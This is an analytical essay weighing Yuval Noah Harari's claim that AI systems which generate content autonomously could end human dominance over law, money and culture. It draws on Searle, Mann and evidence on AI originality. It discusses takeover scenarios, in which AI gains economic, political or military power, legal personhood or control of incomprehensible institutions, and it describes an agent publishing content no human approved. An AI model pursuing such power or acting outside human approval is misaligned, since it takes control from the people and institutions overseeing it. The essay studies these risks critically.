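# Could AI that creates content on its own end human dominance over collective affairs?

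## The claim and the argument for it

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, a bestselling history of humankind. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Economist published his essay about machines that generate language, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He wrote that language is the material of almost all human culture. Human rights, for example, come from stories people told and laws they wrote, not from DNA. The same is true of gods and of money, which has value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it. A machine that handles language well therefore has access to the things that hold a society together.

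The essay contrasts AI with older technologies such as the printing press and the radio, which spread human ideas but never produced any. AI, Harari wrote, "can create completely new ideas, completely new culture." He expected it to imitate human models at first and to move away from them year by year, until people might find themselves living "inside the dreams of an alien intelligence". He foresaw "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part." This follows from his definition of history as the interaction of biology (the need for food and sex, for instance) with culture (the laws and religions that shape how people eat and mate). If AI came to produce the culture, people would supply only the biology.

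Harari uses several of his key words loosely, so they need definitions. *Content* here means text, images, music, video or code that people or machines can read, share and act on. *Collective affairs* are what a society decides or shares together: law, government, money, religion, public opinion and accepted knowledge. *Human dominance* means that humans, taken together, originate and select most of what steers collective affairs. Originating means being the source of new content or ideas, and selecting means deciding which content gets published, promoted, believed, copied or dropped. The definition covers humans taken together because most people in most periods have had little say in the laws they lived under. Even a dictatorship counts as human dominance, because the dictator is human.

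### How the claim developed

The argument begins in *Sapiens*, which appeared in English in 2014. The Romanian news report *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI* summarises the book as saying that humans came to dominate the planet because they could build shared beliefs, which let strangers cooperate in very large numbers. Money, nations and institutions draw much of their authority from collective agreement. Harari calls them shared fictions, though he does not mean that they are lies. A banknote buys bread because enough people act as if it will. In that account only humans invent fictions. It is a short step from there to the 2023 essay's argument that, if the power to invent fictions made humans dominant, a second inventor threatens their position.

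Harari was already giving the warning a month before the essay, as Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*. That September he put it more strongly, saying in remarks carried by Fortune (2023) that AI would "very likely" eat up all of human culture "in the next few years" and then start producing a new culture of its own. If "few years" means a short period, this has not happened, and in 2026 Harari was saying that humans remained in control.

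Harari's emphasis then moved from what AI makes to what it does. The 2023 essay refers to "AI tools" throughout, and even its contrast with the press begins "Previous tools". His vocabulary changed around the time of *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks. In a talk from that period, Big Think's *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, he said that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, and make decisions and come up with ideas that people cannot anticipate. By early 2025, in an interview with the Belgian magazine Knack (Knack's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2025)), he was distinguishing AI from the wheel, writing, the press and the atom bomb because people decided how to use all of those, while AI makes its own choices.

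He opened with that point at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI an agent and compared it to a knife that can decide for itself what to cut. He then made his broadest claim, that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", and named law, books and religion. He also said that every verbal thought had until now started in a human mind, but that soon "most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine."

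Later in 2026 Harari's account of the danger changed again, though his conclusion stayed the same. In 2023 he had invoked Descartes' demon and Plato's cave, and feared that people would end up trapped behind an illusion of AI-made stories without noticing. Now he talked mostly about institutions that nobody can understand. He told The Economist in August that money is a way to build trust between strangers, and that AI systems will soon grasp the whole economy in more detail than any person could. He expects people to hand finance over to them as a result, and says that in ten years people may know as little about it as cows and chickens know about the markets that govern their lives (Hindustan Times, *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*). He cited cryptocurrencies, which he called "AI money", as a sign that this shift in trust had begun. The example is weak, because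 Bitcoin runs on fixed rules that people wrote and involves no AI model, but it does show that many people will trust a financial system whose workings they could not explain.

In an October interview for Czech television, he called the fear "collective dementia". Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reports that he also described AI systems there as "bureaucratic natives", because humans evolved in the forest and find the office alien, while an AI banker can hold every transaction of the bank in memory. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is the most recent of these conversations to appear. It came out on 18 November, but they recorded it in August, so it reflects the same stage of his thinking as the Economist interview. In it he extended the worry to government and scientific research, over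 five, ten or twenty years.

A false story has power only over people who believe it, but a bond market has power even over people who have never heard of it. An AI-designed successor to the bond market could have the same power without persuading anybody. The fear of illusion and the fear of incomprehension therefore require different evidence.

### A warning with a condition attached

Harari does not present the outcome as fixed. He told Knack in 2025 that humanity had not lost control of the world, or at least not yet. In the August 2026 interview, according to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he said that AIs would take control within ten years if the race continued at its present pace, but that this was not inevitable and the decision still lay with people in 2026. He criticized technology leaders who call the outcome unavoidable, including Elon Musk, because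 he thinks they are disclaiming responsibility. In an exchange with the journalist Maria Ressa in London on 5 October, printed in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said, "Right now, we are still in control," and added that good decisions could keep it that way.

His statements are in some tension with each other. According to the Hindustan Times account of the August interview, he thinks a handover of finance to AI looks almost inevitable, and his Davos sentence about everything made of words is unconditional. The most charitable reading is that he is describing where commercial and military competition leads if nobody intervenes, and that he thinks governments can intervene. His proposals fit this reading. In 2023 he asked for safety checks before release, like those for drugs, and for a law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI. In October 2026 he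 told Ressa that he did not want to stop AI development. He said existing systems could do much good in medicine and transport, but he opposed the race to build AI more intelligent than humans.

### How AI systems write and publish

A *language model* is a very large mathematical function. It works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is thus a product of many small steps:

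P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The term P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and each later term is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The program usually draws at random among the likely tokens, so the same request can produce a different text each time.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. In later rounds they adjust the numbers again, using people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a computer can grade, so that the output is useful as well as plausible. The finished model can produce a new paragraph that no person wrote, but only because it learned from the writing of millions of people. Both facts matter to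 whether AI "originates" anything, though people on each side of the argument tend to mention only one.

Some critics conclude that AI is glorified autocomplete because it works by predicting the next token. At Davos, Harari replied by asking whether the human mind is so different. He suggested that people watch for the next word that comes into their heads and see whether they know where it came from. Introspection is poor evidence about how brains work, so his reply does little to show that a model thinks. But his argument doesn't require models to think, because a law written by next-token prediction would bind people as firmly as any other if a parliament passed it.

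A language model on its own only answers, whereas an *AI agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can take many steps without a new instruction. Suppose somebody gives an agent the goal of running a blog on local politics and building its readership. The program sends the model this goal and a list of available tools, such as a web search, a text editor and the blog's publishing interface. The model outputs a command in a fixed format, such as a search query. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next pass. On later passes, the model writes a draft, revises it, issues a command to publish it, and requests the visitor figures, which then influence the choice of the next topic. The agent saves notes to a file so that it can continue the work the next day.

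After a few hundred passes the blog may have thirty articles, and its owner may have read none of them. This is *autonomous content generation*, in which an AI system produces a particular item that no person has specified or approved. The owner still chose the goal, pays for the computing and can switch the program off. If the program waits for the owner's approval before publishing each article, the content is no longer autonomous in this sense, although the model and the prose may be the same.

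### The five premises

Harari has never laid out his case as a formal argument. Put in order, it has five premises.

1. **Control of collective affairs rests on shared content.** Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can carry them, Harari said at Davos, but to raise an army somebody must first persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate, and that takes words. His 2026 remarks on banks, courts and governments extend the thought from stories to the records and procedures of institutions.

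2. **AI can originate such content.** This is the point of the printing-press contrast. His favourite evidence comes from the board game Go, where in 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat the world champion, as he told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País, by inventing a new way to play. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a constitution or a creed has neither, so the example establishes less than he takes from it.

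3. **AI can do this without human direction.** A person directs content by setting the goal, choosing the content or approving its release. Harari's talk of agents belongs here, and so does his forecast that AI systems will soon manage bank accounts, file lawsuits and run companies with no executive behind them.

4. **The content will reach people and move them.** The 2023 essay has most to offer on this premise. Harari pointed to QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers treated anonymous online messages as a sacred text, and suggested that a machine might write the next such scripture. He expected people to argue about abortion or Ukraine with bots they took for humans, a pointless exercise for the person, since a bot has no real opinion to change, but a useful one for the bot, which can refine its message. He expected many to rely on a single AI adviser in place of newspapers and search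 engines. And he recalled Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after claiming publicly that a chatbot had become sentient. Harari thought the claim probably false. What struck him was that a man would risk a good job for a chatbot.

5. **The influence that AI gains leaves human hands, and people do not recover it.** At Davos Harari told the story of Vortigern, the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against his northern enemies and lost the country to them. He called it part myth. To Ressa he offered a generalisation: no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and chickens do not control humans.

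The premises are unevenly supported. Experiments bear on the premise about reach and persuasion, and a long record of social science bears on the one about shared content. Harari bases the last premise on a legend and an analogy between species. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because people can design AI to serve them, retrain it and shut it down, and chickens never had such power over humans. Within human societies, too, the cleverest people have seldom been in charge. These objections do not refute the premise, but a reader who accepts it will want other reasons. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on people) have tried to give some.

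### Weak, middle and strong versions

People who disagree about whether AI could end human dominance often have different claims in mind. On the *weak version*, AI content becomes one notable influence on collective affairs, alongside newspapers, schools and parties. This requires only premises 1, 2 and 4: shared content matters, AI can produce it, and it reaches and moves people. Premise 2 need only hold in an undemanding sense, because even derivative text can shift opinion. Humans could direct every item, so the weak version could be true while human dominance, as defined above, continued.

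The *middle version* says that AI comes to outweigh humans in originating and selecting shared ideas. It includes premise 3, the absence of human direction, and adds a requirement about quantity, since "outweigh" means more than half of what counts. It also requires AI systems to do much of the selecting, which Harari's claim about most of our words leaves out. An editor who picks one article from fifty machine drafts is still doing the selecting. AI systems could take over that role by ranking what people see, for example, or by answering a question with one source and leaving out the others. If all these conditions were met, human dominance would have ended, but perhaps only for a time, since legislators could restrict the systems and readers could abandon them.

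On the *strong version*, humans permanently lose the ability to steer collective affairs. This version needs all five premises, and the fifth combines two claims. The first is that influence passes to no human at all. If it moves from the public to the company that owns the AI, a few humans are dominant and the strong version is false. The second is that something prevents people from taking influence back. Harari mainly proposes incomprehension as the obstacle, arguing that people cannot reform a financial system they cannot understand. He was describing the strong version when he told Ressa that wrong decisions could put the world "in the hands of something else" within a very short time.

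Each added premise is another place where the argument can fail. For illustration, someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. A person can therefore find each of Harari's steps plausible and still doubt his conclusion.

### Takeover by force, job loss and propaganda

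The claim is distinct from the fear that machines will overpower people. Harari opened the 2023 essay by setting aside the older worry that machines would physically kill or enslave people, and in October 2026 he said again that he did not expect robots to come down the street shooting. *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI* reports that he described to Suleyman a future in which cities keep working and businesses may thrive while people stop understanding the systems that run them. An AI's ability to break into computer networks is alarming for other reasons, but it is little evidence about who will write the laws.

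Job loss is a separate matter too, although Harari often mentions the two together. At Davos he forecast that "AI immigrants" would take many jobs and change every country's culture. Either could happen without the other. A country might automate most of its work while its citizens still elected governments and argued about policy. Nearly everyone in another country might keep a job but get most of their news, advice and moral opinions from machines.

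The situation this claim describes is hardest to distinguish from propaganda that people make with AI, and the 2023 essay does not distinguish the two. Its example for the American election of 2024 is AI tools "that can be made to mass-produce political content", and whoever makes them do so has a goal and a message. However much harm such a campaign does, the people who run it hold the influence, and humans remain dominant. By October 2026 Harari was making the distinction himself. He said that fascism is not the worst case because "Fascism is still human", a remark The Nerve used for its headline. Real cases will often fall in between. For example, a campaign manager might tell an agent only to win votes and never look at what it publishes.

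## Does running a society come down to words?

All three versions of the claim depend on the first premise, that control of collective affairs rests on shared content. If that premise is false, a machine could write better than any person and still have no more say over a country than a good novelist.

Harari's case that running a society comes down to words is the argument of *Sapiens*, that shared beliefs let millions of strangers cooperate. Money is one of his examples, and in 2023 he pointed out that more than 90 per cent of it is only information on computers. In October 2026, in Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*, he called banks, courts, religion and the state "bureaucratic systems" and named them as the source of human power. The two accounts fit together well enough, since bureaucracies run on files, forms and rules, which also consist of words.

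Harari infers from this that AI will take over whatever is made of words. At Davos, he reasoned that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. But an institution can be made of words without being controlled by whoever uses words best, and few countries have been governed by their best writers. Harari's argument also needs the premise that skill with an institution's words brings control of the institution.

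His best example is Judaism. He said that it gives ultimate authority to words in books, and that humans have authority only because they learn those words. An AI can remember every Jewish book, which no rabbi can do. But the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, contains a story that counts against his argument. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure, and a voice from heaven declares him right. The others outvote him anyway because the law "is not in heaven". They held that the voice had no vote, even though they did not doubt that it knew the law better than they did.

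### What turns paper into money

The American philosopher John Searle worked out in detail how people make institutions out of words. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, begins with the puzzle that the paper in his hand is objectively a twenty-dollar bill, but only because people think it is.

He explains this with a parable. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because it is high and solid. Over the years it decays until only a line of stones remains. If people still treat the line as a boundary that they must not cross, the stones do the wall's old job, although anyone could step over them. Searle calls this a *status function*, a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. He gives the general form as:

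**X counts as Y in context C.**

The printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Searle calls such facts *institutional facts*. They carry rights and duties. The bill's holder may buy things with it, and a driver with a parking ticket must pay, whether or not she wants to. This is why he calls status functions "the vehicles of power in society".

Searle supports Harari on the need for language and goes further. Nothing in the physical scene marks a status, so people have to represent it in words or other symbols. A dog can watch a man carry a ball across a line, but it cannot see him score a touchdown. Searle argues that money, property, government and marriage all require language, but that language can exist without them.

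Searle gives no support to the word "fictions", however. A person can be wrong about her bank balance in a way that a novelist can't be wrong about the plot of a novel she is still writing. This matters in practice because a better storyteller may displace a story by telling another, while displacing a currency means changing what millions of people accept as payment and everything that depends on it. Searle's own salary, for example, came from a university, went into a bank, and was then paid out to a credit card company and two tax authorities.

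### One bill, three drafters

Suppose a parliamentary clerk drafts a one-sentence bill that requires owners to keep dogs on a lead in public parks. A lobbyist for a maker of dog leads happens to write the same sentence, word for word, and an AI system does too, without being asked. None of the three texts binds dog owners. Then a member of parliament introduces the sentence as a bill, a majority votes for it under constitutional procedure, and the head of state signs it. Once the law takes effect, a park warden may fine people who break it.

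Searle's formula describes this well because it can be stacked, with the Y of one level becoming the X of the next. In his own example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as a contract. In the parliament, marks on a page count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a bill once a member introduces it, the bill counts as a statute once the legislature enacts it, and the statute counts as a reason to fine somebody. The drafter's identity makes no difference at any level, so a machine's sentence can become law as easily as a clerk's. But only people with the right standing can move a text from one level to the next, however good the drafting is.

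The draft and the statute have the same *content*, but the statute also has *authority*, the recognised standing that makes a text binding, which nobody could detect from the wording alone. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (Larue, 2022) gives an older example, the Latin announcement "habemus papam" ("we have a pope"), which takes effect only when the right person says it in the right setting.

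Informal standing matters in much the same way. In the comments on an Econlib reply to Harari's 2023 essay, a reader recalled that he opposed the invasion of Iraq when George W. Bush argued for it but began to waver when Tony Blair did. Another reader answered that Blair had moved him because Blair was famous and powerful, and asked how a bot with an English accent would ever get him to listen.

However, a society could keep every formal power in human hands and still lose much of its influence over what its laws contain. When legislators pass a nine-hundred-page bill without reading it, they exercise their full authority, but the drafter has chosen nearly everything in it. Human dominance, as defined earlier, requires people to select what steers their affairs, and voting on an unread text barely counts as selecting.

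### Do institutions need words at all?

Some philosophers think that Searle, and by implication Harari, overstates the importance of language. Frank Hindriks argues this in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*. Tieffenbach quotes the philosopher Colin McGinn, who similarly asks why people who all regard certain things as money, and use them that way, would also have to say so. McGinn grants that marriage requires the concept of marriage, but he thinks that people who share the concept don't need to utter the word.

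Hindriks and Francesco Guala have a rival theory, which Larue explains with two tribes and two hunting grounds. The tribes cannot hunt in the same place at the same time, and they do not talk to each other. Either division of the grounds would suit both, but neither tribe knows which one the other expects. A custom that whoever arrives first hunts first would solve the problem. Once each tribe expects the other to follow the custom, neither gains by breaking it. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*. In Hindriks and Guala's theory, institutions are such customs, and people follow them because they benefit from doing what others expect.

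If that is right, a text changes an institution only when it changes what people expect of one another. If a chatbot convinces a shopkeeper that the euro is a collective illusion, he will still take euros, because his landlord and suppliers do. A thousand convinced shopkeepers would do the same, as long as each thought the others still believed in the euro. A message that everybody knows everybody else has heard, such as a central bank announcement, helps to bring down a currency by persuasion. One-to-one conversations with a chatbot don't create that shared knowledge. They could still shift private opinion a great deal, and they could do more if people knew that their neighbours were hearing the same thing.

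According to Larue, Searle replies that an equilibrium is neither sufficient nor necessary for an institution. Rowers who keep time with each other have not created an institution, and American property rights exist because federal institutions create and enforce them. Larue adds that how an institution arose is a different question from what it is. Both sides may be right about different cases, since two tribes can share a hunting ground without using words, but nobody could run a pension system that way.

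Searle uses an example from the economist Hernando de Soto that shows how much written content adds. In Egypt and elsewhere, many families live on land that their neighbours recognise as theirs but for which they have no title deed. Their neighbours' acceptance is enough for them to stay there, but a bank won't lend against the land without a document. Harari is talking about large societies, where most dealings are between strangers and documents make possible transactions that local agreement cannot.

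### Force, wealth and organisation

Even so, people obey for reasons that have little to do with belief. In *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history that began to appear in 1986, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four kinds of power. Ideological power comes from control over meaning, norms and ritual. Economic power comes from control over production and exchange, and military power from organised violence. Political power, in his sense, is the state's central regulation of a territory. Mann does not think any one of them explains the other three. Harari's stories belong mostly under ideology, and his bureaucracies under politics and economics.

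Mann also argues that large populations put up with rulers they despise because the rulers are organised and the population is not. He calls this organisational outflanking. Villagers may all agree that their landlord is a thief, but they will still pay the rent if he can assemble forty armed men before they can agree on a day to refuse it.

According to La Nación's *Yuval Noah Harari, sobre los peligros económicos y políticos de la IA*, Harari said that Stalin could make every Soviet citizen listen to a speech on the radio, but that real control required their sincere trust, which would have taken millions of personal relationships. Yet Stalin ruled for about a quarter of a century without those relationships. Police, prison camps and control of the food supply made pretended trust sufficient.

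In his May 2023 Econlib reply, the economist Pierre Lemieux did not dispute that societies rest on shared stories. He called Harari's argument more sophisticated than the usual Luddite scare and agreed that people might fall for bots. He doubted that AI would come near human intelligence soon, because human minds and culture had taken a few hundred thousand years to develop together, but that doubt looks less plausible now. His main objection was to Harari's remedy of state regulation. He feared that a government in charge of AI would end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals", and he thought the risk lower if many people and firms shared the technology. A theory of power that dealt only with stories would not account for his worry about who commands.

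Harari can reply that force also depends on words. He said at Davos that an army must first persuade strangers to cooperate, a shorter version of an argument David Hume made in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume observed that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts, but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. Stalin's policemen, too, had to recognise an order as an order. The same reply applies to wealth, since a fortune consists largely of deeds, shares and bank balances that courts will uphold. Searle came to think that money needs no physical object, only a system of recorded numbers and the rights that go with them.

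This is the best defence of the first premise, and it succeeds up to a point. All four of Mann's sources of power depend on language and acceptance, but language is only part of what power requires. For example, a typist who prepares an army's orders to open fire does not command the army.

### How a writer of words could gain power

An AI system that produces text could gain ideological power directly by writing things that people believe and repeat. At Davos, Harari imagined AI systems founding a religion with millions of followers and asked whether governments would extend religious freedom to its AI priests. Such a religion could begin without any change in the law, but it would need people to join it.

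An AI can gain economic power only if somebody gives it money or the law lets it own some. In the interview with Jiménez Barca, Harari said that a person could already give an AI a few million dollars and tell it to make more, and that it might then buy and sell whole companies. The rules did not yet permit an AI to do this on its own account, he added, but a change in *legal personhood* could remove that obstacle. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold property and to sue. Harari told his Davos audience that the category already includes companies, rivers in New Zealand and some Hindu gods. Human executives or trustees make the decisions for all of these, whereas an AI could make its own. Harari wants governments to forbid legal personhood for AI. According to *মানুষের বিশ্বাসের ধারণাই বদলে দেবে এআই*, Ajker Patrika's Bengali report of his August 2026 interview, he pointed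 to an Argentine initiative that would let bots run companies.

To gain political power, the system would need officials to appoint it to an office, or to follow its advice so regularly that the office became a formality. Military power is the hardest to gain through writing, because soldiers would have to accept the system's orders or commanders would have to connect it to weapons. Except in the case of ideology, then, the system would need the cooperation of people who already hold power and could refuse. They may have reasons to cooperate, such as profit or fear of a rival state, but those reasons come from competition, not from the fact that institutions consist of words.

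### How much of the premise survives

The premise is partly right. Large societies cannot run courts, currencies or armies without shared content, and most of that content is now in writing. But content alone is not enough to control a society, because authority, incentives and organised force also determine whose words have influence.

The modest reading is enough for the weak version. The middle version requires more, because in it AI systems do much of the selecting. In public life, selecting often means voting, lending, appointing or passing laws, which require standing as well as fluency. The premise could support the middle version if the people with standing came to approve whatever AI systems proposed.

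The premise alone is not enough for the strong version. AI systems would also have to gain some of the other kinds of power, or people would have to lose the ability to withhold their acceptance. Harari believes that acceptance is already shifting. In ČT24's *„Jsme krávy budoucnosti,“ míní historik Harari. Varuje před AI migranty*, he says that people are losing trust in human media, governments and banks and placing it in algorithms instead. He offers no measurements, and someone who lets an algorithm choose her videos has not agreed to obey it. But Searle's theory allows for what Harari fears, because if authority depends on what people collectively accept, they could come to accept a machine's ruling as final. They could later change their minds, but by then they might be like Mann's villagers, who all object to the landlord but cannot organise a refusal.

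## Can AI produce original content?

The second premise is that AI can originate the content that institutions depend on. Harari claims that AI can create a completely new culture, and that claim needs a stricter test than whether the wording is new. A language model asked for a limerick will almost certainly produce a sequence of words that nobody has written before. So would a program that picked words at random, but nobody would expect its output to become the basis of a religion.

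### Three kinds of creativity

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) sorts such ideas by how people arrive at them. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds something unnoticed within a conceptual space, her term for the rules and habits that make up a style of thinking, as when a composer writes a good new fugue. *Transformational* creativity changes the space itself. Boden's examples include the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring when chemists thought of such molecules as open strings. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she describes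 transformational cases as the deepest because they produce ideas that the old way of thinking made impossible.

The same distinctions apply to collective affairs. A minister who extends the deposit on bottles to batteries is combining ideas. A tax official who finds a new way to arrange existing allowances is exploring. The limited liability company was closer to a transformation, since it let people own a business without owing its debts, which ordinary partnership rules did not allow.

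Boden also distinguished P-creative (psychological) ideas, which are new to the person who has them, from H-creative (historical) ideas, which no one has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there is no largest prime number has had a P-creative idea, although Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. With a language model, P-creativity is harder to establish than H-creativity. The model's training data may include a large share of everything people have published, so an apparent insight may have come from a forgotten article.

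Boden held that AI can model all three forms of creativity. She regarded the question of whether a computer could "really" be creative as philosophical, and Harari's argument does not depend on the answer.

### Children, models and a teapot

Some psychologists think language models are the wrong kind of system to have new ideas. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) group the models with writing and print, as technologies that pass on what people already know. They call the models "efficient imitation engines" and contrast them with children, who know far less but find things out.

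One test asked participants to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, and adults about 95 per cent. The language models ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. When asked only which object goes best with a compass, the best models did about as well as the humans. Another test used a machine that lights up when somebody puts the right object or combination of objects on it. Young children discover the rule by playing, but the models were much worse at working it out.

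These scores are out of date. The best model in the tool test was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the paper's title ends with "yet", which leaves room for later models to do better. The tool test was also multiple choice, so it measured whether a model could recognise a new use for a teapot, not whether it could think of one. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025) tested newer models with the light-up machine. It found that they readily discovered rules in which any one of several objects works, but struggled with rules that require two objects together, even when the evidence was just as good. Human adults make the same mistake, and young children make it less often. The models apparently learned this bias from the people who wrote their training data.

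The sceptical case survives only as an explanation. Training on text rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whereas a child with a light-up machine can test her guesses by seeing whether it lights up, regardless of what anyone has written about it. If that difference matters, AI should be most original where it can test its guesses against something other than human writing. The strongest examples of AI originality fit that prediction fairly well.

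### Move 37

In the second game of its March 2016 match against the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move, the 37th of the game, that hardly any professional would have played. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win.

DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, had trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, and that network gave move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand. A second network, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from any position. AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations and chose the move despite its low probability. A program that only imitated human players would almost never have played it. In Boden's terms, the move was exploratory because it stayed within the rules of Go, though it broke conventions that players had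 treated almost as rules.

The later change in human play is better evidence for Harari than the move itself. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program stronger than any human to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human decisions changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not found in earlier records, and these novel moves were good more often than before.

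A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the novelty was the players' own. Some of them surely memorised the program's openings and so copied the machine's ideas. Others may have learned from it that the old conventions were optional, and then looked for new ideas themselves. Either way, players adopted ideas from an AI system because those ideas won games, and within a few years this changed a human tradition more than two thousand years old.

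### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics also has a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Lean is a programming language for proofs. An author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to measure how often AI can solve problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and that 652 of those in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue remained open. Bloom picked the 68 he considered most significant and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each, with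 a budget of $300 per problem. The models had up to 72 hours and an offline library of mathematics papers, but no internet connection.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of the five on all six attempts, once for only $47, but failed every attempt at most of the other problems. Epoch called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

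They soon became more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many came from one release that month, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, in which OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public.

Only part of that release has been checked mechanically. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and for those the remaining doubt is mostly whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Epoch had Bloom review every AI-translated Lean statement for its own benchmark. The other manuscripts depend on expert readers, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI had already found correctness hard to establish without expert review when it attempted ten research-level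 problems in February, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

Lean also cannot show how many other problems the model failed to solve. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog (Willison (2026)) that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A large number of failures would make the model look less capable, but it would not affect whether the ten results are new.

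The most admired result concerns a question that Erdős asked in 1946: given a number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? He conjectured that the largest possible count grows only barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements for which the count grows faster than he conjectured. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes one mathematician who credited AI with "original ingenious ideas". It also quotes Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. The proof took 18 pages, but its translation into Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

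This is H-creativity by any reasonable standard, and it shows that AI can produce a new idea of value. The result appears to combine existing mathematics with a thorough exploration of an old problem. It is too early to say whether any of the recent proofs will transform a field, since mathematicians are still reading them.

### Whose discovery?

In biology, a dispute over credit broke out within days after Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) on 23 September 2026. The company said that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

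*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude agents to find interesting, little-studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists did the laboratory work and found that the virus copies the row into a series of short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

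Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist whose group is in Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published, but for three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Zimmer's New York Times report, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, quotes Mestre's worry that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the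 system, that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

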